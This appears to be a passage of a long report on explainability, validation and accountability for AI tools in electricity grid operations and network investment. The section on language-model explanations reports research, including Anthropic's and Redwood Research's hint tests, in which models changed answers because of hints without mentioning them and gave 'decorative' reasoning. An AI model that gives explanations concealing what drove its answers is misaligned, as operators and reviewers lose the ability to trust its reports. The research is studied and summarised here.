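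Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, the operator could use the explanation and discard the model. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, the user may not know when. Black boxes also make it hard to add outside information. For example, an engineer who hears by phone that a power station may fail can't tell how much of that risk an opaque reserve tool has already included.

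Companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a simple public formula worked as well. Rudin also doubts that secrecy is needed to stop people gaming a model, because a well-designed measure should reward only real improvements. This argument is more convincing for a credit score than for a reserve tool, which generators could game by changing the availability they declare.

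Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stronger proposal, places the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that the rule would leave few black boxes in high-stakes use.

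Critics reply that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet people rely on those explanations. They argue that an approximate account can help a doctor predict how an output would change, especially alongside information about the tool's reliability and training data. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that explaining a single output can show details that a general account misses. The evidence is mixed on whether explanations make people rely on tools more wisely.

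Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong fits stand-in models better than Shapley values. In the reserve example, the credits of 450 and 250 MW are exact as averages, but they leave out information, such as the 300 MW that appears only when the tool has both inputs.

Evidence from other fields mostly shows small gaps in accuracy between opaque and readable models. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, black boxes averaged 0.917 and a readable additive model 0.900, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In health screening, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine and 0.8439 for CatBoost, a more opaque model made of many decision trees. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug research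 tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. It also covers a study of public policy uses that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that readable models were not inherently more explainable.

Power system studies seem at first to favour opaque models. Hertel and colleagues forecast TransnetBW's demand up to 24 hours ahead for the year to September 2025:

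| Forecasting method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last day of the same type | 325.9 MW |
| Neural network trained on one year of local data | 213.4 MW |
| Chronos-2, with no local training | 156.2 MW |
| Neural network trained on 8.75 years of local data | 150.2 MW |

The first method is fully readable but has more than twice the error of the last. *Data-driven Insights for Informed Decision-Making* (2025) also found that a neural network predicted demand in Libya better than XGBoost, another opaque method, and several traditional statistical models, which project demand from its own past values.

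But these studies didn't test the best readable alternatives. Repeating the last similar day is a crude rule, and neither study included an explainable boosting machine. Rudin criticized comparisons of modern neural networks with a 1984 decision tree method for the same reason. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the choice of method matters. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, predicted quantities best.

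*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) is a fairer test. It compares a readable model for transmission operators with XGBoost and traditional methods on the same data. The model adds up separate components, including one for the effects of holidays and other events, and the study reports accurate forecasts for both whole utilities and individual points on the network. So for demand forecasting, an operator has good reason to follow Rudin's weaker proposal and ask for the error of a serious readable model before buying an opaque one. The case is less clear for solar forecasts from satellite images, since Rudin accepts that neural networks have greatly improved image analysis.

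### Reasons written by language models

Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences. In some energy tools, the language model only describes what another model did. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) combines SHAP with automatically written explanations, which a reader could compare with the SHAP credits. Checking the reasons is harder when a language model makes a recommendation and then explains it, because there may be nothing to compare the explanation with.

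*eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant, designed at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, that would analyse procedures, suggest actions to control room staff and simulate the results. The preliminary test covered a much smaller task, matching equipment names between two models of the grid, so it provides little evidence about the quality of the assistant's operational advice.

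A model's written explanation of its answer is faithful if it reflects how the model produced that answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore calls measuring faithfulness an open problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that these explanations are faithful: a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process.

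*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple test of a model's explanation. Researchers add one factor to a question, then check whether it changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. In one such test in 2025, the AI company Anthropic put hints in questions and found that its models often used the hints without mentioning them.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on thirty models in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*. All of them sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a hint. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned the hint. All thirty mentioned hints less often when the hints were right, though there were far fewer of those cases. The exact rates are uncertain because the scores depended heavily on which model judged the transcripts, and many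 newer models show only a summary of their reasoning. An assistant used on the grid might similarly repeat a preference from the previous shift's log and justify it with engineering reasons.

Other tests have had more mixed results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed written steps one at a time to see whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the answer changed in 74% to 88% of cases on five of six tasks, but the study classes most models' reasoning as "decorative". A step whose removal doesn't change the answer isn't necessarily false, since the model may be able to reach the same answer in another way.

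Kalyvas and colleagues prompted ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own verdict on it, then checked whether the verdict changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the researchers first prompted the models for the key evidence, the edits matched human reasoning better but reversed the verdict less reliably. An explanation that an engineer finds more convincing can therefore be a less accurate account of the model.

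An operator can treat a written reason as a prediction and test it. If the assistant recommends starting a plant because a power line is near its limit, staff can raise the limit in the input and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, the line was probably not the reason. The design by Choi and colleagues tests the suggested action instead, by running it on a digital twin, a simulation based on the physics of the grid, before a person decides. This can show that an action is safe even if the stated reason for it is false.

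### Testing without an explanation

Validation means testing whether a tool's outputs are accurate enough for a stated use, and it doesn't require anyone to explain them. It usually starts with a test on past data that the developers didn't use for training. Hertel and colleagues trained their own networks on data up to September 2023, used the next year's data as a validation set and kept the following year's for the final test. A buyer can ask for the same separation and for the error of a simple rule on the same days, because an average error of 150 MW means little without a comparison.

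Tests on past data can still overstate a tool's accuracy. Hertel and colleagues used reconstructed weather instead of the forecasts available at the time, and they note that real accuracy would be lower. A fair test gives the model only the data the control room would have had, with the same delays and gaps. If someone else trained the model, the buyer should also ask whether the training data included the test period.

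An overall average can hide large errors in the conditions that matter most, so the operator needs to see the average error for each type of weather and day. Suppose a forecast is off by an average of 200 MW on 350 ordinary days and 900 MW on 15 foggy ones. The yearly average is 229 MW. A new version is off by 180 MW on ordinary days and 1,300 MW on foggy ones, which lowers the yearly average to 226 MW. The update looks like a small improvement, but it adds 400 MW to the average error on foggy days, when staff need the forecast most.

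A measure that gives more weight to large errors can reveal part of this. Chronos-2's average error was 4% higher than that of the best local network, but its root mean square error, which squares errors before averaging, was 11% higher. The larger gap indicates more large errors. Both general-purpose models did poorly on several days near public holidays.

Reserve needs a different test, because nobody observes the correct amount. The operator can count how often the actual shortfall exceeded the recommended reserve. If the tool is meant to cover 99% of hours, about three failures in 300 comparable hours is normal. A tool that always recommended 5,000 MW might never fail, but it would waste money, so the test has to include cost.

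Running a new tool beside the old one, as NESO planned for Volta, tests it with live data and real faults in the data feeds. This works well for forecasting tools, because both forecasts can be checked against the same outcome. It is less conclusive for a scheduling tool, because staff follow the old schedule and nobody sees what would have happened under the new one. Simulation can provide some of that missing evidence.

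A second model helps after the trial ends. Suppose each of two models misses 5% of sudden drops in wind. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of the drops. If both use the same weather forecast, the figure could be close to 5%. The operator therefore needs a second model with different inputs and methods, and staff need to know what to do when the two disagree.

### How much a clean record proves

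A tool may pass every test and still fail later. If it fails with probability p in each case, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, and for large n the answer is close to

p = 3 / n

A tool that passes 300 comparable cases without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. A tool that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 cases in a row almost one time in twenty. For a daily decision, 1% means three or four failures a year. An operator that wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 cases without a failure.

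The cases also have to be comparable and independent. A year contains 8,760 hours, but the hours of one storm share the same weather and largely the same forecast error, so they count as little more than one case. If a tool has been through five severe storms without failing, the exact formula still allows a failure rate as high as 45% in such storms, and thousands of calm hours don't lower that figure. Older storms add cases, but they struck a grid with fewer batteries and solar panels, so a good forecast in one of them may be weak evidence of how the tool will do in the next storm.

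Updates also weaken the evidence, because the operator tested an earlier version. If a vendor retrains a model every month, each version gets only about 30 days of live use. Even a month without failures is consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% a day. If the contract allows it, an operator can recover some evidence by running every new version on a fixed set of difficult past cases before use. It should withhold some of those cases from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the model to pass them.

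*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) calls for rigorous testing, validation and human oversight before operators use generative AI. Some of that testing has to use invented cases to cover the rarest conditions. Engineers can give a reserve tool a simulated storm with next year's solar capacity and check whether the recommendation rises as the forecast becomes less certain. An explanation, such as a Shapley breakdown or a readable curve, can show that the tool is ignoring wind in the storm. The operator can then set a minimum reserve by other means until the vendor has corrected the model.

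## How model outputs become balancing actions, costs and shortfalls

A wrong reserve recommendation affects customers only through further steps. The system operator forecasts demand and renewable output, sets a reserve requirement to cover the likely errors, and buys the reserve. It then instructs plants, storage and flexible users, and those instructions affect prices. Weeks or months later, somebody may review whether the decisions were sound.

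### From forecast to price

The right amount of reserve depends on how far off the forecast could be, and an estimate of that range of possible error is harder to check than the forecast. If the forecast is 6,000 MW and the solar panels produce 5,700 MW, the forecast was 300 MW too high, but one afternoon's output can't show that the estimated range was wrong.

People also have to choose how much risk to accept. In its Frequency Risk and Control Report, Britain's NESO weighs the risk of a serious change in frequency against the cost of preventing it. According to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, outside reviewers thought the 2025 edition's general approach was sound but found that it lacked detailed validation and used a simplified model of frequency. NESO's report relies on conventional simulations and probability estimates, so weak validation is not limited to AI. Energy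 Live News reported that Ofgem suspended the 2026 edition in March because the 2025 edition had taken so long.

The operator can buy reserve in advance at auction, or pay a plant to run below its limit so that it can raise its output later. The second method changes which plants run. In the earlier dispatch example, plant A supplied 400 MW at £50 per megawatt-hour and plant B supplied 200 MW at £80, which cost £36,000 an hour. Suppose the operator needs 100 MW of reserve, only plant A can respond fast enough, and plant B can produce no more than 250 MW. Plant A drops to 300 MW, plant B rises to 250 MW, and a third plant supplies the last 50 MW at £200. The running cost rises to £45,000 an hour.

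Buyers may pay far more than the extra £9,000. Many markets, including those in much of the United States, pay every plant the price of the most expensive one needed. That price rises from £80 to £200, so the bill for the hour rises from £48,000 to £120,000, unless buyers have already fixed their prices by contract. In Britain's balancing market, NESO pays each plant the price in its own accepted offer, so the bill stays closer to the cost of the individual actions. In either market, an unnecessary 100 MW of reserve costs far more when few plants have spare capacity than when many do.

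Countries differ in how often they review balancing actions, costs and shortfalls. New Zealand's rules require the system operator, Transpower, to review its own performance every month, which it does in its *Monthly System Operator performance report* (2026). Britain's NESO also reports regularly on its performance, and condition C7.5 of its licence requires it to analyse a particular event if Ofgem or the energy secretary asks. A review that starts only after an event will probably miss a model that leads the operator to buy slightly too little reserve every hour, because this may not cause an event.

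### Why the saving appears before the risk

Suppose reserve costs £10 per MW for an hour and a shortfall costs £1,000 per MW, which includes emergency purchases and any disconnected customers. One more megawatt of reserve costs £10 for certain and saves £1,000 if the operator turns out to need it. It is worth buying as long as

1,000 × (chance of needing it) > 10

The operator should therefore stop when the chance of a shortfall has fallen to 1%. In other words, it should cover 99% of cases.

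The standard deviation measures the spread of forecast errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero, 99% of them lie below 2.326 standard deviations. With a true standard deviation of 500 MW, the operator needs 2.326 × 500, or about 1,163 MW, of reserve to cover them. If the model's estimate is 400 MW, the operator buys only about 931 MW.

| For one hour | Model assumes 500 MW (correct) | Model assumes 400 MW |
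|---|---|---|
| Reserve bought | 1,163 MW | 931 MW |
| Cost of reserve | £11,632 | £9,305 |
| True chance of a shortfall | 1% | 3.1% |
| Average cost of shortfalls | £1,694 | £6,111 |
| Total expected cost | £13,326 | £15,416 |

The mistaken model saves about £2,330 an hour on reserve but adds about £4,420 an hour to the average cost of shortfalls, so customers lose about £2,090 an hour. Only the saving, nearly £56,000 a day, appears in the accounts straight away. The extra cost is zero in about 97 hours out of 100 and averages about £140,000 an hour in the rest.

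Counting shortfalls is a slow way to find the mistake. In 100 independent hours, the operator should expect one shortfall with the correct model and about three with the mistaken one. But by chance, the correct model will have three or more shortfalls in about 8% of such periods, and the mistaken model will have one or none in about 17%. A manager who sees a month of lower spending and one shortfall could reasonably conclude that the new tool works well.

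Comparing the actual forecast errors with the spread that the model assumes is much faster. After 100 independent hours, the measured standard deviation will usually be within about 35 MW of the true 500 MW, so an assumption of 400 MW will already look doubtful. The operator has to know the assumed spread to make this comparison. If the vendor doesn't state it, the operator can divide the recommended 931 MW by 2.326 to recover the 400 MW, but only if the vendor has said that the recommendation covers 99% of cases and assumes a normal distribution.

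An underestimate of this size is plausible. NESO's average demand forecast error from April to June 2026 was about a quarter above its five-year average, and 500 MW is a quarter above 400 MW. This doesn't show that NESO bought too little reserve, since the reserve it needs depends on much more than demand errors. Real errors tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so even 1,163 MW would probably cover less than 99% of cases.

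### Four systems in use

The main argument for recalculating reserve each day is that the spread of errors changes with the weather. Suppose the standard deviation is 300 MW on settled days and 700 MW on unsettled ones, and both are equally common. A fixed reserve of 1,163 MW is almost always enough on settled days but falls short in 4.8% of hours on unsettled ones. An operator that buys 698 MW on settled days and 1,628 MW on unsettled ones buys the same amount on average and keeps the risk of a shortfall at 1% on both. The benefit depends on how well the model predicts which days will be unsettled.

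NESO's Dynamic Reserve Setting model, an AI tool, adjusts reserve in this way. Experts can adjust how much risk to accept in the Smith Institute's reserve model for NESO. In the example, lowering coverage from 99% to 98% would save about £1,360 an hour. Somebody would have to choose that setting and could later answer for it. Underestimating the spread saves more money and adds more risk, but nobody has decided to accept that risk.

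Better solar forecasts reduce the errors that reserve is held to cover. techUK's *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's trade association, credits AI solar forecasts with saving NESO around £30 million a year in balancing costs and about 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in total. The government's September review gave the same £30 million, so both figures probably come from the same source. If balancing costs ran all year at their April to June 2026 rate, £30 million would be about 1% of the annual total. The saving is an estimate, because nobody can observe what NESO would have bought with the old forecasts.

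The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has used a forecast uncertainty measure since 2018 and explains the method in its public *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines*. The measure comes from a Bayesian network, a statistical model that learns from past data how large forecast errors tend to be in different conditions, such as high temperatures or strong winds. This is a form of machine learning, but it is easier to inspect than a neural network. AEMO compares the measure with the spare capacity it expects over the next three days and issues a public warning if there is too little. It doesn't use the measure to buy a fixed quantity of reserve.

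AEMO issues its more serious warning, short of expected power cuts, when spare capacity falls below the greater of the uncertainty measure and the loss of the largest single source. Suppose the largest source provides 700 MW. If the model's output is 900 MW, AEMO warns when spare capacity falls below 900 MW. If a fault reduces the output to 300 MW, AEMO still warns below 700 MW. The conventional rule therefore limits the harm from an output that is too low, but not from one that is too high, which could lead to needless warnings and, if AEMO then intervenes in the market, unnecessary costs.

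The Nordic system operators automated a different step, the selection of bids, when they launched a common market for manually activated reserve in March 2025. Software selects the cheapest workable set of bids across the region for every 15 minutes. Staff previously did much of this work, for periods longer than 15 minutes. The software solves an optimisation problem and doesn't learn from data, so its choices can in principle be explained, even if a market participant can't reproduce them. Operators can use machine learning earlier, in the imbalance forecasts that determine how much reserve each one requests.

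Balancing prices in the Nordic countries swung more widely after the launch. The algorithm may not be the cause, because shorter periods expose brief shortages that an hourly average would hide, and other Nordic power markets also moved to 15-minute trading in 2025. Still, the change shows that automation can alter prices considerably even when the step that selects the bids uses no machine learning.

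| System | Output | Role of machine learning | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESO Dynamic Reserve Setting | Recommended reserve | Central | Reserve varies with expected conditions |
| NESO solar forecasting | Expected solar output | Central | About £30 million a year saved |
| AEMO forecast uncertainty measure | Size of error to allow for | Central, with a conventional minimum | Warnings reflect expected conditions |
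| Nordic automated balancing market | Selected bids and prices | None in selecting bids, possible in the forecasts | Wider price swings after launch |

### When the tool is unavailable

Any of these systems can fail because of a lost data feed, a vendor's outage or a cyberattack. Staff have hours to prepare a schedule by hand if a day-ahead tool fails, but only minutes if a real-time tool does. NESO's staff already prepare schedules by hand in the 47-step analysis that Volta may replace.

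At first, staff can keep using the last good output if they know how old it is. An hour-old solar forecast may be adequate under a clear sky but badly wrong as a weather front arrives. After that, they need a simpler method, such as a public weather forecast combined with a record of similar days. A less accurate forecast requires more reserve. If the standard deviation rises from 500 to 650 MW, the operator in the example needs about 1,512 MW of reserve and pays nearly £3,500 an hour more. An operator that has never measured the errors of its fallback method can't work out how much more reserve it needs.

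Manual dispatch is harder to scale up. The UK government reported 200,000 instructions for June 2025, an average of about 280 an hour. If each took two minutes by telephone, more than nine people would have to talk continuously. Staff would instead issue fewer, larger instructions, mostly to big power stations, and leave many small batteries unused. The system could remain secure but would cost more to run.

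If the uncertainty measure is missing in Australia, AEMO can still use the size of the largest source as a threshold for warnings. If the Nordic software fails, the national operators have to select bids themselves, with less chance of finding a cheaper one across a border. Staff at any operator have to record when they switch to a manual method and back. Otherwise a reviewer may credit or blame a tool that was not running at the time.

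### Britain's heatwave of June 2026

The inquiries that followed a recent British dispute about balancing decisions set out in unusual detail what a regulator wants to know after a difficult day on the grid. The dispute concerns people, procedures and records. No source found so far blames AI for any part of it, and the case is not evidence of whether AI tools perform well or badly.

In the week of 22 June 2026, extreme heat affected Britain and much of Europe. Temperatures peaked at 37.7°C, a record for June, and the wholesale price of electricity rose above £500 per megawatt-hour on 23 June (Lorenzo Young, *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system*, 2026). That day NESO issued an emergency instruction on its undersea cable link with the Netherlands and requested emergency assistance over a link with France. It also issued electricity margin notices, which ask the market for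 more capacity, for 24 and 26 June. The notice for 24 June was the first ever issued in summer.

In *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, Craig Dyke, who directs system operations at NESO, attributes the strain to low wind, reduced output from gas plants, high demand, network limits and unhelpful flows on links with other countries. The control room used reserve, flexible demand and trades with neighbouring operators. No customers lost power. Frequency fell as low as 49.66 hertz, below the normal operating range of 49.8 to 50.2 but above the statutory minimum of 49.5. Customer disconnections can begin at 48.8.

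A frequency within the legal limits shows that supply roughly matched demand, but not that NESO held enough reserve to cover the next failure. A system with no reserve can run at exactly 50 hertz until a large power station trips. To judge whether the system was secure on 23 June, a reviewer has to work out what would have happened if a major plant or cable had failed that evening.

The same distinction may explain an apparent conflict over the network. Dyke states that no lines or cables were overloaded, while *Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits* (Jones, 2026) reported that leaked NESO papers recorded five constraint breaches on 23 June. Operators commonly set a constraint low enough for the remaining lines to cope if one fails, so power flows can exceed it without overloading any line as long as nothing fails. Ofgem has yet to say whether NESO breached any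 limits.

### The allegations and the inquiries

On 7 July Claire Coutinho, then the Conservative shadow energy secretary, wrote to the Information Commissioner about claims from a whistleblower at NESO. NESO's *Investigation following alleged whistleblowing* (2026), the final terms of reference for an outside investigation, lists four allegations:

- that NESO deliberately altered operational records to avoid scrutiny under freedom of information law
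- that senior managers told control room staff to keep "live documents" without a version history when the system was under stress, so that no audit trail would exist
- that staff were working in this way on 23 June, when frequency fell below normal limits
- that corporate affairs staff, to protect NESO's reputation, urged the control room not to take certain stabilising actions, and that no record of this remained.

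NESO's chief executive, Fintan Slye, responded in a letter to Ofgem, *Conditions during July Hot Weather* (2026). He wrote that NESO had policies and procedures to prevent interference and the destruction of records, but took the allegations seriously. NESO had already asked the law firm Eversheds Sutherland to investigate. Under the first version of the investigation's terms, the firm would report to one of NESO's non-executive directors, and Slye would receive regular updates.

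Coutinho called this arrangement "a complete sham" in Parliament on 15 July, according to Hansard. She objected that it would not examine whether NESO had met security standards, and that staff whom managers had not selected would have to ask them for permission to take part. But Slye's letter had offered anonymity to those who gave evidence. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, replied that the grid had remained stable and that it was irresponsible to suggest it had been at risk.

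The final terms were stricter. A panel of three, including an Ofgem director and a representative of the government as shareholder, took over supervision. Any employee could contact Eversheds directly and confidentially, and the terms no longer listed Slye among those who would receive updates. Ofgem had pressed NESO for a full examination in its letter of 13 July, *Reviews of system conditions and operation at the end of June* (2026).

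Ofgem opened a separate inquiry into the question that the lawyers would not answer. On 17 July it used condition C7.5 to require a technical review of the whole week, as set out in its *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system*. The NESO director leading the review works separately from the other executives and reports to a committee of non-executives, and a group chaired by Ofgem oversees the work. NESO is still analysing its own conduct, but Ofgem can interview control room staff anonymously and will reach its own conclusions. Ofgem excluded the June events from its routine assessment of NESO, *End-scheme assessment of NESO’s BP3 performance* (2026), published on 2 September.

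Eversheds interviewed 36 witnesses and published its findings on 19 October. It did not substantiate the allegations. EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026) reports that the firm found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records, or that corporate affairs staff had directly interfered with control room decisions. The firm also found problems with culture and governance. Some witnesses said senior leaders did not understand the control room's work or the pressure on its staff. NESO accepted all the recommendations.

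Slye resigned on 3 December. *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership* (Jamie Young, 2026) quotes the Eversheds report on a "significant disconnect" between the control room and NESO's leadership, and on engineers' "high levels of stress and concern" about whether they could secure enough supply. Shanks told Parliament that the board wanted fresh leadership and that the government agreed. Slye said it was the right moment to leave an organisation that had grown much larger. Kayte O'Neill, the chief operating officer, became interim chief executive.

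Shanks also revised ministers' earlier account of the summer. Later analysis indicated that NESO's reserves during the June heatwave may have been below the required level, according to Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026). If Ofgem confirms this, the heatwave will be a real case of the problem in the reserve example, although no AI was involved. Customers kept their power, and more than five months passed before the minister publicly acknowledged that reserves might have been too low.

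As of 5 December, Ofgem has not decided whether NESO kept the system secure or followed all required procedures. NESO's final technical report is due by 11 December. Ofgem expects to publish its conclusions on security and compliance by 31 January 2027 and a report on lessons for future heatwaves by 31 March. Ofgem has not worked out how much each cause contributed or what the week cost consumers, and it could still open an enforcement investigation.

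### The records a reviewer needs

Ofgem's *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026) lists 30 items in the terms of reference for the technical review. None mentions AI, but many would be hard to answer if a tool bought from a vendor had supplied the forecast or recommended how much reserve to hold. The table covers the main items and assumes the tool runs on the vendor's computers and sends the operator only its outputs.

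| What Ofgem asks for | What the operator could supply |
|---|---|
| Errors in demand, wind, solar and margin forecasts, compared with the usual errors and those in similar conditions | Yes, if it saved every forecast as it arrived |
| Whether the forecasts took account of extreme heat | Only with the vendor's help, since the answer depends on the inputs and training data |
| How the expected margin changed, and when the problem became apparent | Yes, if it kept each update with its time of arrival |
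| Operating plans from the day ahead to real time | Yes, from its own files |
| The options available, the actions taken and the basis for each decision | The recommendation and the staff's reasons for accepting it, but not the tool's reasons or the options it rejected |
| The timing of actions and reasons for any delay | Yes for its own actions, but the vendor would have to explain a late output |
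| Reserve and similar services used, delivered and remaining | Yes, from meters and contracts |
| Whether NESO broke security standards or constraint limits, and when it noticed | Mostly, from its own network model and measurements |
| Whether staff could realistically have carried out the planned response to a fault | Partly, if it recorded what staff saw on their screens |

Ofgem therefore asks for two kinds of reason, and a control room engineer using an opaque tool can give only one. The engineer can explain that it was sensible to accept a recommendation of 931 MW because the tool had a good record, the weather looked ordinary and a second forecast agreed, but can't explain why the tool recommended 931 MW rather than 1,163 MW. The first explanation may be enough for an inquiry into a single evening, but an inquiry into why reserve was too low throughout a hot week would need the second.

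Even with good records, comparing errors "for similar conditions" is also difficult after a record heatwave because there may be only a few comparable days.

Ofgem told NESO not to alter, delete or overwrite anything relevant, including emails, chats, call recordings, control room logs and shared documents with their version histories. The list doesn't name model versions, input data or training records, but it ends with any other relevant electronic record, which would include any of these that NESO holds. The contract determines whether a vendor must keep its own copies.

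Delay makes this worse. Ofgem commissioned its review 24 days after the events of 23 June. If a vendor retrains a model once a month and overwrites the old version, there is about an 80% chance that the version used that evening would already have been gone. Eversheds did not substantiate the claim that managers told staff to keep live documents with no version history, but a vendor that regularly overwrites a hosted model also leaves no version history, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

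Old versions also matter if somebody questions the analysis done after an event. Watt-Logic, a blog critical of NESO, repeated a whistleblower's claim, made to the Mail, that colleagues were "re-running the models" to make 23 June look more secure. The claim is unproven, and rerunning models is a normal part of any technical review. An outsider can use the original inputs, settings and results to check whether a rerun was honest. If the tool was bought, the operator would need to save these records on the day or require the vendor to do so.

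## How model outputs become investment and capacity spending

An investment committee that approves replacing a transformer may never learn whether the old one would have failed, and customers pay for the new one either way. Regulators therefore have to judge much of this spending by the reasons for it.

### Ranking equipment by risk

Network companies commonly rank equipment by its expected loss:

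risk = chance of failure in a year × cost of the consequences

The consequences of a failure include repairs, injuries, pollution and power cuts, each given a value in money. An AI tool might estimate the chance of failure, while engineers or a separate model estimate the consequences. Here is an invented example with two transformers.

| Transformer | Chance of failure in a year | Consequence | Risk per year |
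|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | £10m | £400,000 |
| B, before the vendor's update | 2% | £15m | £300,000 |
| B, after the update | 3% | £15m | £450,000 |

Before the update, the company would replace A first. Afterwards B is at the top of the list, although both transformers may be in the same condition as the day before. B overtakes A once its chance of failure passes 2.67%, so a rise of two-thirds of a percentage point is enough. The order is just as sensitive to the £15m estimate of the consequence of losing B. If the true figure is below £13.3m, A stays first after the update.

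The transformer with the highest risk is also not always the best one to replace. Suppose a new transformer has a 0.5% chance of failure, and replacing A costs £2m while replacing B costs £3m. Replacing A removes £350,000 of risk a year, or £175,000 per £1m spent. Replacing B removes £375,000 a year, but only £125,000 per £1m spent. A therefore still ranks first on value for money after the update.

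Britain's local network companies already calculate risk with a shared public formula, the Common Network Asset Indices Methodology. It is conventional engineering arithmetic and involves no AI. Engineers give each item a health score H, based on its age, location, use and inspection results, and then calculate

chance of failure = K × [1 + CH + (CH)²/2 + (CH)³/6]

K depends on the type of equipment, and C is 1.087. The formula treats any score below 4 as 4. An item with a score of 10 is ten times as likely to fail as a new one. A move from 6 to 7 raises the chance of failure by about 48%, nearly the same proportional increase as B's rise from 2% to 3%. But an engineer can trace the move from 6 to 7 to a particular oil test or inspection and argue about it. The formula may be less accurate than a good learned model, but everyone involved can see what changed.

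### The evidence for changing the order

If the company asks to spend money on B instead of A, a regulator would need:

- the results from both versions for A and B, and a list of other equipment whose rank changed
- the cause of B's rise, in particular whether it came from new data about B or from retraining
- an inspection or oil test of B that doesn't depend on the model
- the accuracy of both versions on past failures, including failures of B's type
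- the basis for the £10m and £15m, such as the number of customers affected and the assumed repair time
- the cost of each replacement and of alternatives such as repair, closer monitoring or a shared spare
- the plan for A, and any money that customers have already provided for replacing it
- a dated record of who reviewed the change and why they accepted it.

The accuracy test is the hardest item to supply. If a company owns 100 transformers like B, it would average two failures a year at a 2% annual chance of failure and three at 3%. Luck could easily produce that difference. To detect it reliably (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real rise), the company would need about 1,400 transformer-years of records, which would take 14 years to collect. A vendor with many customers could collect that much evidence sooner, which is a good argument for buying such a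 tool. But the regulator would then need to know whether the other customers' transformers were similar.

Acting on the ranking also removes some of the evidence about whether it was right. If the company replaces B, nobody can see whether B would have failed. The company can recover some of this evidence by taking apart the equipment it removes and checking for the predicted damage.

### Which costs customers must pay

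In the United States, state commissions usually let a utility recover its spending plus a return if the spending was prudent. The test is whether a reasonable manager could have made the same decision with the information the company had, or should have had, at the time. Later outcomes don't count, so replacing equipment can be prudent even if it would have lasted another 20 years, and a careless decision is still imprudent if it turns out well. The utility generally has to prove that its spending was prudent, although some regulators presume it was until a challenger raises serious doubt.

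A utility may not recover money it spent prudently, because many states also require equipment to be "used and useful" to customers. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court let Pennsylvania stop Duquesne Light from recovering about $35 million it had prudently spent on nuclear plants it later cancelled. Regulators can also cap recovery in advance. According to RTO Insider, Texas regulators approved two gas-fired plants for Entergy Texas but limited the construction costs it could recover to $2.4 billion. Neither case involved AI, but the same rules would apply to equipment that an AI tool recommended.

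Under the prudence test, a utility that replaces transformer B only because its score rose has a weak case, since a reasonable manager would at least ask why the score changed. The case is much stronger if the utility tested the new version of the model, inspected the transformer and compared the costs. The test therefore allows a utility to use a model it can't fully explain, provided it had other good reasons for its decision.

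British regulation works mostly in advance. Ofgem sets a price control, which limits what a network company can collect from customers, usually over five years. The current one for local networks runs from April 2023 to March 2028, and the one for transmission from April 2026 to March 2031. Each company submits a business plan with engineering and cost justifications. Ofgem compares the proposed costs with other companies' costs and with past spending, then sets an allowance. If the company spends more or less than the allowance, it shares the difference with customers.

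The regulator approves a programme of work, so a company can often change which transformer it replaces without asking for more money. In return, it has to deliver an agreed reduction in risk across its network. This creates a problem if the company also controls the risk model. In the example, the update adds £150,000 a year to B's recorded risk, so replacing B counts for more towards the target even though customers get the same new transformer. Local network companies therefore need Ofgem's approval to change the common method. A bought AI tool can help them decide where to look, but they can't simply substitute its scores for the agreed ones.

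In July 2026 companies discussed AI and investment decisions at Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, where applicants test real or hypothetical uses against the regulator's guidance with a panel of independent experts. Ofgem published the findings on 13 August as the participants' views, not its own policy. Participants thought that people must remain accountable for investment decisions and need to see the data, assumptions and reasoning behind an AI recommendation. They thought companies should not rely on a recommendation for a major investment without this information.

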